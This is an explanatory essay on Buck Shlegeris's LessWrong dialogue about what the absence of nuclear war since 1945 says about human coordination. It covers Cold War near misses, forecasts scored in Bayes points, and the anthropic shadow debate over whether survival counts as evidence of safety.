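# Buck Shlegeris's "How good is humanity at coordination?" and the anthropic shadow argument

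## The post and its two readings of the nuclear record

*How good is humanity at coordination?* is a short essay by Buck Shlegeris on what to conclude from the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who later became chief executive of the non-profit Redwood Research, posted it on 21 July 2020 to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The question matters in practice because people who think humanity handles nuclear weapons badly also tend to think an AI catastrophe is much more likely. Commenters added an argument Shlegeris had not used, that survivors would see a peaceful record however dangerous the world had been. Philosophers use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that survivors could not have seen.

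Most of the essay is a dialogue between a pessimist, "Me", and an optimist, "Them". The pessimist sees a mess of near misses and reckless decisions, and doubts that people can handle extremely dangerous technology. The optimist looks at the result, which could hardly have been better, and takes it as evidence that people handle such technology well. Shlegeris leans towards the pessimist but gives the optimist the last long speech, and ends by admitting to being "very confused". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that the optimist's part mostly matched his own views.

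The outcome did surprise people. Avey (2023) writes that early in the nuclear era, many feared there would soon be a nuclear war unless states banned the weapons or put them under international control. States did neither, yet no nuclear war followed, and even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been very rare.

### The near misses

The pessimist starts from near misses, events that could have led to nuclear use but did not. The think tank Chatham House says the world has been lucky, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have several times prevented disaster. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) gives humanity a D for how it handles existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), and says that without Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov there might already have been a global nuclear war.

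Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, when a computer reported several missiles coming from the United States. In the popular version, which Sweeney (2022) retells in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, Petrov's job was to alert his superiors for an immediate counter-strike, and he kept the alarm to himself. In Podvig's (2025) less dramatic account, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically. Petrov found no visual confirmation, knew that the system was new and unreliable, and doubted that anyone would start a war with a handful of missiles, so he reported the alarm as false.

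If he had confirmed it, higher command centres would still have made their own assessments. At most, they could then have sent a "preliminary command", which opens the communication channels for a launch order without giving one. After that, the Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

Arkhipov's case is better supported, though the testimony is thin. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, had to surface among American ships and aircraft to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute, has reconstructed what followed. Planes passed 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and cannon firing. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, called for an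 urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and nobody passed the order on.

The men who later described that order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but in his one public talk about it he used the word "nuclear" only to refer to a newspaper headline. If the account is right, a blocked stairway and a calm colleague kept Savitsky from firing his torpedo.

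The pessimist can also point to leaders' willingness to risk war. During the same crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, finds it sobering that Kennedy went ahead while believing this, even if his figure was too high.

Shlegeris's example of recklessness is the "dead hand", a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union certainly built Perimeter, a set of rockets that could broadcast launch orders directly to missile silos, but it is less clear whether a machine could ever have given those orders on its own. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published conflicting testimony on this in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. One general said the Soviets had explored an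 automatic trigger and dropped it as too dangerous. Several other officials said the military had installed one, to be activated only in a crisis.

Podvig's earlier *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces a 1985 document in which a Central Committee official complains that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation has received too little attention, which suggests that no such system existed at the time. Podvig concludes that Soviet command and control never ran in that mode. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise describes a system that leaves the decision to one person in a bunker, which is alarming but falls short of a doomsday machine.

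### Ellsberg's book

Many of the pessimist's stories come from *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) by Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age* (Norris 2018) reviews the book's main disclosures. Presidents had quietly given military commanders the authority to launch in some circumstances, so many more people could launch nuclear weapons than the public believed. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Ellsberg that an American first strike would kill about 600 million people. The Air Force once asked him to evaluate a plan to bolt a thousand rocket engines to the ground and briefly stop the Earth's rotation, so that Soviet missiles would miss.

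The optimist replies that this is a single book by an activist, that someone will always describe any situation as a near disaster, and that Ellsberg exaggerates nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The last complaint has some merit. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, Ellsberg says that a war between the United States and Russia would leave perhaps 1% of people alive, and treats this as settled. But the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds large uncertainties about the fires, their smoke and how societies would respond, and these compound along the chain from explosion to famine.

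Ellsberg was a nuclear war planner, not a climate scientist, so a reader can discount the famine figures heavily and still believe most of what he reports from inside the Pentagon. Declassified papers independently confirm that President Eisenhower delegated launch authority to some commanders, and Norris, a historian of the American bomb programme, praises the book's command of the latest scholarship.

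### Bets on outcomes and bets on conduct

The optimist distrusts stories and proposes to settle the matter with bets the two could have made in 1945 on how many nuclear weapons states would use in war over the next fifty years and how many people would die from them. The optimist's answer to both is zero. That is a little low for deaths, since the United States alone, as Tegmark notes, has paid over $2 billion in compensation for radiation exposure from uranium handling and nuclear tests. The pessimist concedes the bets on outcomes but claims to have won nearly every bet on conduct, such as whether someone would build a doomsday machine, and so to have lost fewer "Bayes points" overall.

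The term needs some explaining. A Bayesian update changes a belief according to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ its probability if B is true)

Suppose the optimist's view gave a 90% chance of no nuclear use and the pessimist's gave 30%. After seeing no nuclear use, someone who began at even odds should favour the optimist 3 to 1. Bayes points express the same update in logarithms. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened receives a penalty of −log₂(p) bits, which is large for confident mistakes and small for mild surprises. The difference between two forecasters' totals is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the odds between them should change.

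In the dialogue the pessimist suggests having given 30% to no nuclear use, and 30% to various reckless acts that the optimist would have put at 5%. With the 90% assumed above, the scores are:

| What happened | Pessimist pays | Optimist pays | Pessimist's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use | 1.74 bits (30%) | 0.15 bits (90%) | −1.58 |
| A reckless act that took place | 1.74 bits (30%) | 4.32 bits (5%) | +2.58 |
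| A reckless act that did not | 0.51 bits (70%) | 0.07 bits (95%) | −0.44 |

One reckless act is enough to outweigh the whole history of non-use. The net result is one bit of evidence for the pessimist's view, which moves even odds to 2 to 1 in its favour.

As the bottom row shows, each reckless act that could have happened but didn't counts for 0.44 bits in the optimist's favor, so about six of them cancel one that did happen. On these numbers, the pessimist comes out ahead on bets about conduct only if more than about 15% of the listed acts took place, but nobody wrote the list in 1945, before the outcomes were known. A list drawn from Ellsberg's book will consist mostly of things that happened. A fairer list would also include acts that apparently didn't. For example, Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. At the end of the dialogue, the optimist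 similarly accuses the pessimist of collecting the worst examples.

The bets are also not independent. American delegation of launch authority and the Soviet Perimeter system were both responses to the fear that a first strike would kill the leadership before it could respond. An optimist who had seen one such arrangement would have expected the other. If the two acts were unrelated, and the pessimist gave each a 30% chance and the optimist 5%, the pessimist would gain 5.17 bits from the pair. If the first act instead leads the pessimist to raise the chance of the second to 80% and the optimist to raise it to 60%, the pessimist gains only 3 bits.

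The 30% for no nuclear use is also suspect, because the pessimist chose it after the fact. The optimist points out that writers of the time, including Bertrand Russell, implied much smaller chances of the actual outcome, and the pessimist agrees. Russell wrote in 1950 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism after a vast loss of population, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened. A pessimist who had given non-use a 2% chance would have lost 5.64 bits on that outcome, and would need three reckless acts to get back ahead of the optimist.

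Even if the pessimist clearly won the bets on conduct, the optimist would still have a reply. Those bets test whether people behave recklessly, not whether reckless behaviour leads to catastrophe, which is what matters in the end. A world in which people are careless but catastrophes are still rare fits both halves of the nuclear record rather well.

### Treaties and deterrence

David Manheim, in a comment on the essay, disputes that the pessimist would have won the bets on conduct. States also took many careful steps. They agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT limits on strategic weapons, and they set up an international inspectorate. South Africa dismantled its bombs, several former Soviet republics gave up the warheads on their soil, and Libya abandoned its weapons programme. Manheim argues that a pessimist who bet against such steps every year would have won in many years,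 but not at the long odds the dialogue assumes. The penalty for a wrong forecast is as heavy for pessimists as for optimists, so a pessimist who gave a new safety measure a 5% chance loses 4.32 bits when one arrives. Tegmark, who is not an optimist, reports that the world's stock of warheads fell from about 63,000 in the mid-1980s to about 16,000.

The more recent record is worse. The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. Inspections under New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Another commenter, ryan_b, suggested that people are good at forming groups to coordinate and that the groups then decay. The history of these treaties fits that suggestion better than it fits either camp's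 view.

Donald Hobson, also in the comments, questions whether reckless-looking acts are good evidence of recklessness. Under deterrence, a state wants its enemy to think it is on a hair trigger, even though it does not want to launch. Careful governments would therefore adopt many of the same alarming postures as careless ones. If the optimist, thinking this through in 1945, had assigned such a posture a probability of 25% instead of 5%, its appearance would provide only a quarter of a bit of evidence for the pessimist's view.

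This explanation works for open threats and visible alerts. It does not account for the secret arrangements, because a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and Ellsberg's two main examples, delegated launch authority and the dead hand, were both secret. But Soviet secrecy also hid caution. Moscow never tried to explain to Washington that its procedures relied on waiting out an attack. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button after a briefing that put Soviet deaths at 80 million. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. Burr and Savranskaya take the story from a Pentagon-commissioned study, which concluded that American analysts had underestimated how far the Soviet leadership was deterred.

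### The missing disasters and Shah's filter

The optimist then argues more broadly that if people coordinate so badly, far more terrible things should have happened by now. The pessimist cites climate change, state bioweapons programmes and the response to covid. The two agree that climate change will reduce the world's welfare by a few percent, though another commenter disputes that estimate. The pessimist complains only that governments still do much less about it than they should.

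The pessimist says that accidental releases from state bioweapons programmes have killed thousands of people, which looks too high. The best-documented release, of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed at least 66. Reaching the thousands requires counting more doubtful cases, such as the Japanese soldiers who reportedly caught diseases that their own army was spreading in China in 1942. The claim that international regulation failed is better supported. The Soviet Union kept up an enormous secret programme after signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, partly because, according to Ellsberg, Brezhnev assumed that the Americans would cheat too.

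The optimist says they would change their mind if covid turned out to have escaped from a bioweapons laboratory. The pessimist cannot see why, since dangerous leaks have happened before and nothing in particular kept them small. Shlegeris writes the optimist's answer as "inaudible" because he does not know how to rephrase what people say at this point.

Shah wrote that the absence of really bad failures, meaning something like the death of a significant fraction of humanity, implies that "there's some filter that prevents really bad failures from being likely". Where the pessimist sees no particular reason why a leak could not have been far worse, Shah thinks there probably is a reason that nobody has found. He applies this argument mainly to accidents, which almost everyone wants to prevent, and much less to wars, which some people want.

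This explains why the covid question divides them. If covid came from a laboratory accident, then an accident that killed millions got past the filter, and Shah would have to conclude that the filter is much weaker than he had thought. The pessimist, who never believed in a filter, would learn little. By the same reasoning, proof that covid had a natural origin should move the pessimist slightly towards Shah. Neither has had to change position, since the origin of the virus is still in dispute. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a laboratory accident was responsible, but judged in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

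At least for Soviet nuclear weapons, we now know some parts of the unknown filter, which can otherwise look like just another name for good luck. Podvig credits the policy of absorbing an attack before responding, the general expectation that a war would follow a long crisis, and the operators' low trust in their own equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one of about thirty command centres obeyed.

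Safeguards like these can also weaken. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any have exploded, although Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little. A commenter called Vaniver raised a more basic doubt about Shah's inference, arguing that the record could be clean without any protective filter if the people who would have recorded the disaster died in it.

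## Whether survival can count as evidence of safety

Rafael Harth took this doubt furthest, in another comment on Buck Shlegeris's essay. Harth thought that nuclear weapons were probably used in most branches of the multiverse, but that those branches hold far fewer people, so most people who look back on the Cold War do so from a peaceful branch. After looking at the list of close calls, Harth did not believe that nuclear use had been unlikely, or that it had been likely and we got lucky.

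This argument assumes that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, so that every possible outcome happens in some branch. It also assumes that we may reason in this way from where observers are, and that using nuclear weapons greatly reduces the number of observers. Harth doubted only the last assumption, and still thought all three together were more likely than either alternative. But the three together can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

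Harth conceded that the absence of nuclear war is still some evidence that people handle dangerous technology well, but thought this evidence was much weaker than it looks. If so, the pessimist in the dialogue has been giving up Bayes points unnecessarily. Shlegeris replied, "I don't really know how to think about anthropics, sadly", and pointed out that a nuclear war might well have left survivors.

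### The overconfidence formula

The idea comes from research on natural disasters. Geologists estimate how often huge eruptions or asteroid impacts happen by counting traces of past ones, but nobody would be here to count an impact that had stopped humans from evolving. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that such counts are therefore too low.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that we are here, the probability that it happened is

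PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The bottom line adds up the ways of surviving: either no catastrophe, or a catastrophe that spared us. Dividing the true probability P by this figure gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

An eruption with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 happens in half of all histories but in only one in eleven of those that still have people in them, so the factor is 5.5. For rare events the factor approaches 1/Q, which here is 10. If nobody could survive the event, it would be absent from every history with people in it, whatever P is, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should put no trust in estimates from the record.

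They use this to challenge a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any accelerator could reach, without destroying them. They reply that if such a collision had destroyed the planet, nobody would be around to report it. Vaniver and Harth make much the same argument about nuclear war.

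The paper deals mainly with natural hazards and hardly discusses nuclear war. It notes that the distant past is generally little help in estimating dangers people create. Researchers can also check some natural hazards against evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as exploding stars in other galaxies, but they can't observe nuclear standoffs on other planets.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

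Whether the record needs correcting depends on what we can infer from the fact that we exist, and philosophers have two main rules for this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class in the world that exists. Your reference class is the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from, such as everyone alive today or everyone who ever lives. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also weight each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers would exist if it were true.

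Suppose a fair coin decides whether a machine creates one person or ten, and you wake up knowing only that the machine made you. Under SSA, the chance that it made ten people is still one half, since somebody would have woken up either way. Under SIA, it is ten times as likely to have made ten people as one.

Both rules have uncomfortable consequences. SSA supports the doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early in its history. SIA favours universes with huge populations, even before any astronomical evidence is considered.

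Lukas Finnveden applied both rules to the nuclear record in the comments under Shlegeris's essay. The two hypotheses, that humans are relatively competent and that they are not, start at 50% each. Finnveden chose the other numbers for illustration:

| What happens to a world | If humans are competent | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
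| Nobody survives | 10% | 70% |

Someone who had never heard of anthropics would note that we live in a world where everyone survived, and that competence made this seven times as likely. That gives odds of 7 to 1 for competence, or a probability of 87.5%.

To apply SSA, Finnveden assumed a finite multiverse and a reference class of everyone alive in the current year. If humans are competent, 70 worlds in every 100 keep all their people, and another 20 keep a twentieth of theirs, which together equals the population of one full world. So 70 in every 71 living people see a world where everyone survived. If humans are not competent, the figure is 10 in every 11. The two hypotheses predict our observation almost equally well, at 99% and 91%, so the probability of competence rises only to about 52%. The peaceful outcome therefore provides 0.12 bits of evidence against pessimism instead of 2.81.

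SIA also weights each multiverse by how many people it contains. The competent multiverse contains 71 full worlds' worth of people and the other contains 11, so our existence favours competence by 71 to 11. Combining these odds with the SSA comparison gives exactly 70 to 10, so the answer is 87.5% again and the survivorship effect cancels out completely.

Harth's conclusion therefore needs both something like SSA and a narrow reference class. Suppose we add to the class ten past people for each present-day person in an undamaged world. Then 70 in every 1,071 people see what we see if humans are competent, compared with 10 in every 1,011 if they are not. SSA now gives a probability of about 87% that humans are competent. Past people exist whether or not a war comes later, so the class no longer contains only people who live after the danger.

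Finnveden thought it was arbitrary to limit the reference class to people alive this year, and took this as a reason to distrust any argument that relies on SSA. The problem is still open. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in astronomy, where estimating how common life is requires first deciding which population we are typical of.

Finnveden also mentioned a practical reason to side with SIA, based on work by Stuart Armstrong. Suppose everyone who sees a peaceful record bets a dollar on competence at even odds. If humans are competent, the people in 70 worlds win, and if not, the people in 10 worlds lose. Someone who cares about total winnings should want everyone to take the bet, even if each person had to risk up to seven dollars to win one. Someone who accepts the 52% figure but reasons this way would therefore act as though it were 87.5%.

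### One world or many

Another commenter, Pongo, questioned Finnveden's use of SSA. SSA tells you to treat yourself as drawn from the observers who actually exist, so if only one world exists, you shouldn't pool the inhabitants of merely possible worlds. On Pongo's version, if humans are competent and somebody survived, the chance that everyone did is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 7/9. Under the other hypothesis, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 1/3. The odds in favor of competence are then 7 to 3, a probability of 70%.

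This calculation still assumes that somebody survives under both hypotheses. But the chance that somebody survives is 90% if humans are competent and only 30% if they are not. Counting survival as evidence too multiplies the odds of competence by three, which brings them back to 7 to 1, or a probability of 87.5%.

The case for counting survival as evidence of safety is strong. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers, picked at random. One holds one bullet and the other holds five. You pull the trigger and live. The odds are now 5 to 1 that you are holding the safer gun, even though you could never have observed your own death. If you had to play again, you would have a 72% chance of surviving with the same gun and a 28% chance if you switched.

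But in a large enough multiverse, some worlds will have survivors under either hypothesis, so the fact that somebody survived is not evidence for either one. Under SSA, only the proportions within the reference class then matter.

Jessica Taylor's model of the Cold War uses a single world and a wider reference class. A Cold War either happens or does not, and the world has either a high or a low underlying nuclear risk, with all four combinations equally likely. If a Cold War happens, it causes extinction with probability 99% in a high-risk world and 10% in a low-risk one. A billion people live before the Cold War period, and another billion live after it unless humanity has gone extinct.

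If you find yourself living after a Cold War, you can rule out the worlds without one and the worlds where it killed everyone. High-risk worlds survive the war 1% of the time and low-risk worlds 90% of the time, and in surviving worlds of either kind, half of all the people live after the war. Under SSA, the odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favor of low risk.

Under SIA the odds are also 90 to 1. The probability of high risk starts lower under SIA, at about 44% instead of 50%, because high-risk worlds contain fewer people on average. The evidence then changes that probability less, so the two rules give the same final odds. They can disagree only if the worlds that the evidence hasn't ruled out have different populations, and here those worlds all have two billion people.

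Finnveden applied SSA to many worlds and counted only people alive now, whereas Taylor applied it to one world and also counted people who lived before the danger. Either of Taylor's choices is enough to make survival informative. If we apply Taylor's numbers to a multiverse where every world has a Cold War, but keep the earlier people in the reference class, 1% of people live after the war under high risk and 47% under low risk, which still gives odds of about 48 to 1 for low risk. If we keep the single world and count only people alive afterwards, the odds are 90 to 1, provided we treat survival as evidence, as in the roulette case. The evidence disappears completely only in a multiverse where the reference class excludes everyone who lived before the danger.

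Even with many worlds, Harth's argument works only if human competence is the same in all of them. If people are careful in half of the worlds and careless in the other half, most survivors live in the careful worlds, and SSA with Finnveden's narrow reference class gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of competence.

### Thomas's Martian

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, disputes the basis of the anthropic shadow argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas thinks the usual analogies have misled people. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes and catch only big fish, you learn little about small ones. But if you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, you can infer from the size of the holes that there are no small fish. In both cases you could not have caught a small fish, so that fact alone doesn't determine what you can infer from the catch.

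If a researcher seeks out centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, we learn little about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. We would learn a lot if the researcher had picked them at random when they were young and they had all reached a hundred. In the narrow SSA calculation, we are like the centenarians the researcher sought out, while in Taylor's model we are like the group chosen in youth.

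In Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, one person lives on Earth in each generation. Before each generation there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and life has a known chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who lives many generations in, finds from the geological record that eruptions have happened with frequency f. Thomas says Jack should conclude that P is close to f, just as someone who tosses a coin many times should conclude that its chance of heads is close to the share of heads observed.

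To support this, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history and learns everything Jack knows about it. A fatal eruption on Earth would not have stopped Jill from existing, so nobody should object if she treats Earth's survival as evidence. The only relevant difference in what they know is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Given everything else they know, neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

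This counts against narrow reference classes. In a multiverse, if Jack's class contains only Earthlings of his own generation, he learns nothing from survival, while Jill may learn a great deal from it. Two people who know the same history would then disagree about how dangerous volcanoes are because of where they live.

Thomas also explains why the factor of 5.5 is wrong. Survival for many generations is evidence that eruptions are rare, but given survival, the observed frequency is evidence that the true rate is higher than it looks. These two effects cancel. Ćirković and colleagues appear to have used only the second, although Thomas finds their exact position hard to determine.

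A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose Q is 0.1, Jack sees one eruption in eleven generations, and P is either 1/11 or 1/2:

| Evidence | If P = 1/11 | If P = 1/2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lasts eleven generations | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| One eruption, given that life lasted | 10% | 39% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | | | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

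Someone who saw one head in eleven coin tosses would get the same ratio of 72 to 1. The overconfidence formula correctly implies that if P is 1/2, survivors will typically find a frequency of about 1/11, but it doesn't follow that survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should multiply it by 5.5 to estimate P.

The step from coins to Mars is the most open to dispute, because the number of people depends on the outcome in Supervolcano but not in an ordinary coin toss. Under some anthropic rules, this dependence means that learning who you are shifts your beliefs towards histories with fewer people. Thomas replies that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances, since otherwise even ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how each toss affects the future population. Thomas expects this principle to be controversial, but rejecting it would not obviously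 save the anthropic shadow argument, because any such shift would also affect Jill, who was never in danger.

Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025) draws the related conclusion that this kind of inference applies to anything subject to uncertain selection and has no special connection to observers. If that is right, one should handle survivorship by asking how the sample came about, as one would with fish or centenarians.

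### Turchin's defence

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin 2022) is the most detailed defence of the anthropic shadow. It appeared before Thomas's paper, so it answers earlier critics. Turchin accepts that SIA seems to cancel the effect but thinks that some of it remains, because dangerous planets may greatly outnumber safe ones. If 10,000 planets have a 1% survival rate and 10 others are perfectly safe, 100 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones will remain inhabited, so we probably live on a dangerous one.

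The arithmetic is right, but it supports critics of the anthropic shadow. The odds that a planet is dangerous are 1,000 to 1 before we count survival and 10 to 1 afterwards, so survival shifts the odds toward safety as much as the critics would expect. The conclusion is pessimistic only because the starting odds were so lopsided. Similarly, Turchin suggests that every habitable planet may face some minimum level of danger, for instance because life needs comets to bring water. Critics can accept that this would be a reason to start out pessimistic.

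Turchin also defends a narrow reference class, arguing that you should treat yourself as a random member of the set of people thinking about the same question. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall had argued that if observers have existed for many thousands of years, a high natural extinction rate is unlikely, since with a high rate most observers would have lived earlier. Turchin replies that only people who can understand the anthropic shadow should count, and that they have existed in significant numbers for only about 50 years.

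This rule is less arbitrary than choosing everyone alive this year, but Turchin concedes that it does not rescue the anthropic shadow argument in the case of nuclear war. People have discussed anthropic reasoning since the 1970s, under the threat of nuclear war throughout. If half of all worlds like ours had a nuclear war within any ten-year period, only about 4% would get through the 48 years that Turchin counts, compared with about 72% if the period were a hundred years. Turchin therefore prefers the hundred-year figure. Turchin also rejects a thousand-year figure because we would then be surprisingly early, but that is the doomsday argument again and has nothing to do with missing evidence of past wars.

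Thomas's paper does not seem to have drawn a direct reply in 2025 or 2026, though people still use the idea of an anthropic shadow. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applied it to world politics, and a commenter called Ape in the coat compared it to believing that a God-given psychic power protects civilisation from extinction. The comparison is fair if someone expects the selection effect to keep us safe. Even if the shadow were real, it would only hide past danger, and people who had been lucky in a dangerous world would still face the same danger.

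Even if survival counts as evidence of safety, the record since 1945 is too short to rule out an annual risk of a few percent. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 10% each year, the probability of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would be only about 1 in 5,000. At 3% a year it would be about 8%, and at 1% a year about 44%.

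## How strong the survivorship effect is if a nuclear war leaves survivors

Someone who agrees with Harth still has to work out how large the distortion is. That depends mostly on how many people a nuclear war would kill, because any survivors would know that a war had happened. If a war would probably have left survivors, as Buck Shlegeris told Harth, then the fact that we haven't had one is still evidence against the pessimist's view.

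Rohin Shah argued more generally that no man-made disaster has killed 10% of humanity, even though such a disaster would leave 90% of people alive to remember it. The closest case Shah gave was the Second World War, which killed about 2%. Shah also thought that a nuclear or biological disaster was far more likely to kill 10% of people than 90% or more. If so, a world that handled such technology badly would mostly suffer disasters that people survived to see.

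### The share of people who see peace

Suppose nuclear war happens in a share w of worlds and kills a fraction d of the people in them. The share of living people who see a peaceful record is then

(1 − w) ÷ ((1 − w) + w(1 − d))

The table compares a dangerous multiverse, where 80% of worlds have a war, with a safer one, where 20% do. The last column shows what someone who started at even odds between the two should believe after seeing peace. It uses SSA and counts only people alive now, which is the most favourable case for Harth. The 63% row uses a published estimate for a war between the United States and Russia.

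| Share of people a war kills | See peace if 80% of worlds have a war | See peace if 20% do | Odds for the safer multiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 22% | 82% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 89% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 63% | 40% | 92% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 95% | 83% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

If a war kills half of humanity, the peaceful record still provides 1.4 of its original 2 bits of evidence. It loses nearly all its value as evidence only if almost nobody survives. If wars vary in severity, d is the average share of people killed, so a small chance of extinction changes little. If one war in ten killed everyone and the rest killed half, the share of people seeing peace in the dangerous multiverse would rise from 33% to 36%.

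Vaniver, who had raised the selection effect against Shah, was at first reluctant to believe in any other large protective filter without "some very careful math". Vaniver then agreed that the effect is much weaker for smaller disasters, and suspected that most risks so far had not been all-or-nothing. Vaniver was still bothered by the word "likely", which can describe either what we should infer about the past or what we should expect in future. For example, someone who won last week's poker game may be skilled or just lucky, and only skill will help next week. Shah accepted the distinction but thought selection would hardly affect the inference, since nobody had expected past disasters to kill even 90% of people.

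Shah conceded that the optimist's position is considerably weaker if most risks are all-or-nothing. The bottom row of the table represents this case, and whether nuclear war belongs there is partly a question of climate science.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the original nuclear winter research, thinks the explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon.

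The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 study of food production after a nuclear war. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) reports that more than 5 billion people would die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict* puts this at 63% of the world's population, and reports 2 billion deaths for the worst war between India and Pakistan. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) gives a toll of about 6 billion for a war between the United States and Russia, or roughly three quarters of everyone alive. If three quarters of people died, half of the people in the dangerous multiverse would see peace.

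The 6 billion figure is based on a war in which fires put 150 million tonnes of black smoke into the stratosphere and all international trade stops. In the calculation, each country feeds only as many people as it can keep physically active, and everyone else counts as starving. Robock and colleagues think such models probably underestimate the damage, because the models leave out radioactive fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and social order.

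Others think the models are too pessimistic. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a long dispute between university scientists and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. They largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there. The research overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* notes that many of the famine studies rely on the same climate modelling. It also covers work suggesting that continued trade and changes in farming could prevent many or all of the famine deaths.

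The National Academies gave no death toll, but noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than states have today. The anthropic argument, though, concerns wars that could have happened during the Cold War, when states did have that many. So d may have been higher for a war in 1985 than for one now.

If the sceptics are right about the soot, d could be below 10%, which would make the survivorship effect negligible. The effect is moderate if the famine models are right. It would hide most of the danger only if about 1% of people survived, as in Ellsberg's figure, in which case 96% of people in the dangerous multiverse would see peace.

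In Lukas Finnveden's example in the same comments, the probability that humans are competent rose only from 50% to 52%. The example assumed that everyone dies in 70% of the worlds where humans are not competent, and Finnveden said the real chance was much lower. If every war in the example killed 63% of people instead, the probability would rise to 79%, not far below the 87.5% you get by ignoring survivorship.

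A defender of the anthropic shadow could change who counts as an observer. Under Turchin's rule, only people thinking about this question belong in the reference class, and a ruined world would have fewer of them. If a war killed 63% of people, and survivors were only a tenth as likely to think about it, the effective value of d would be 96%. But it seems odd to leave out the other survivors, since they would know there had been a war without thinking about observer selection.

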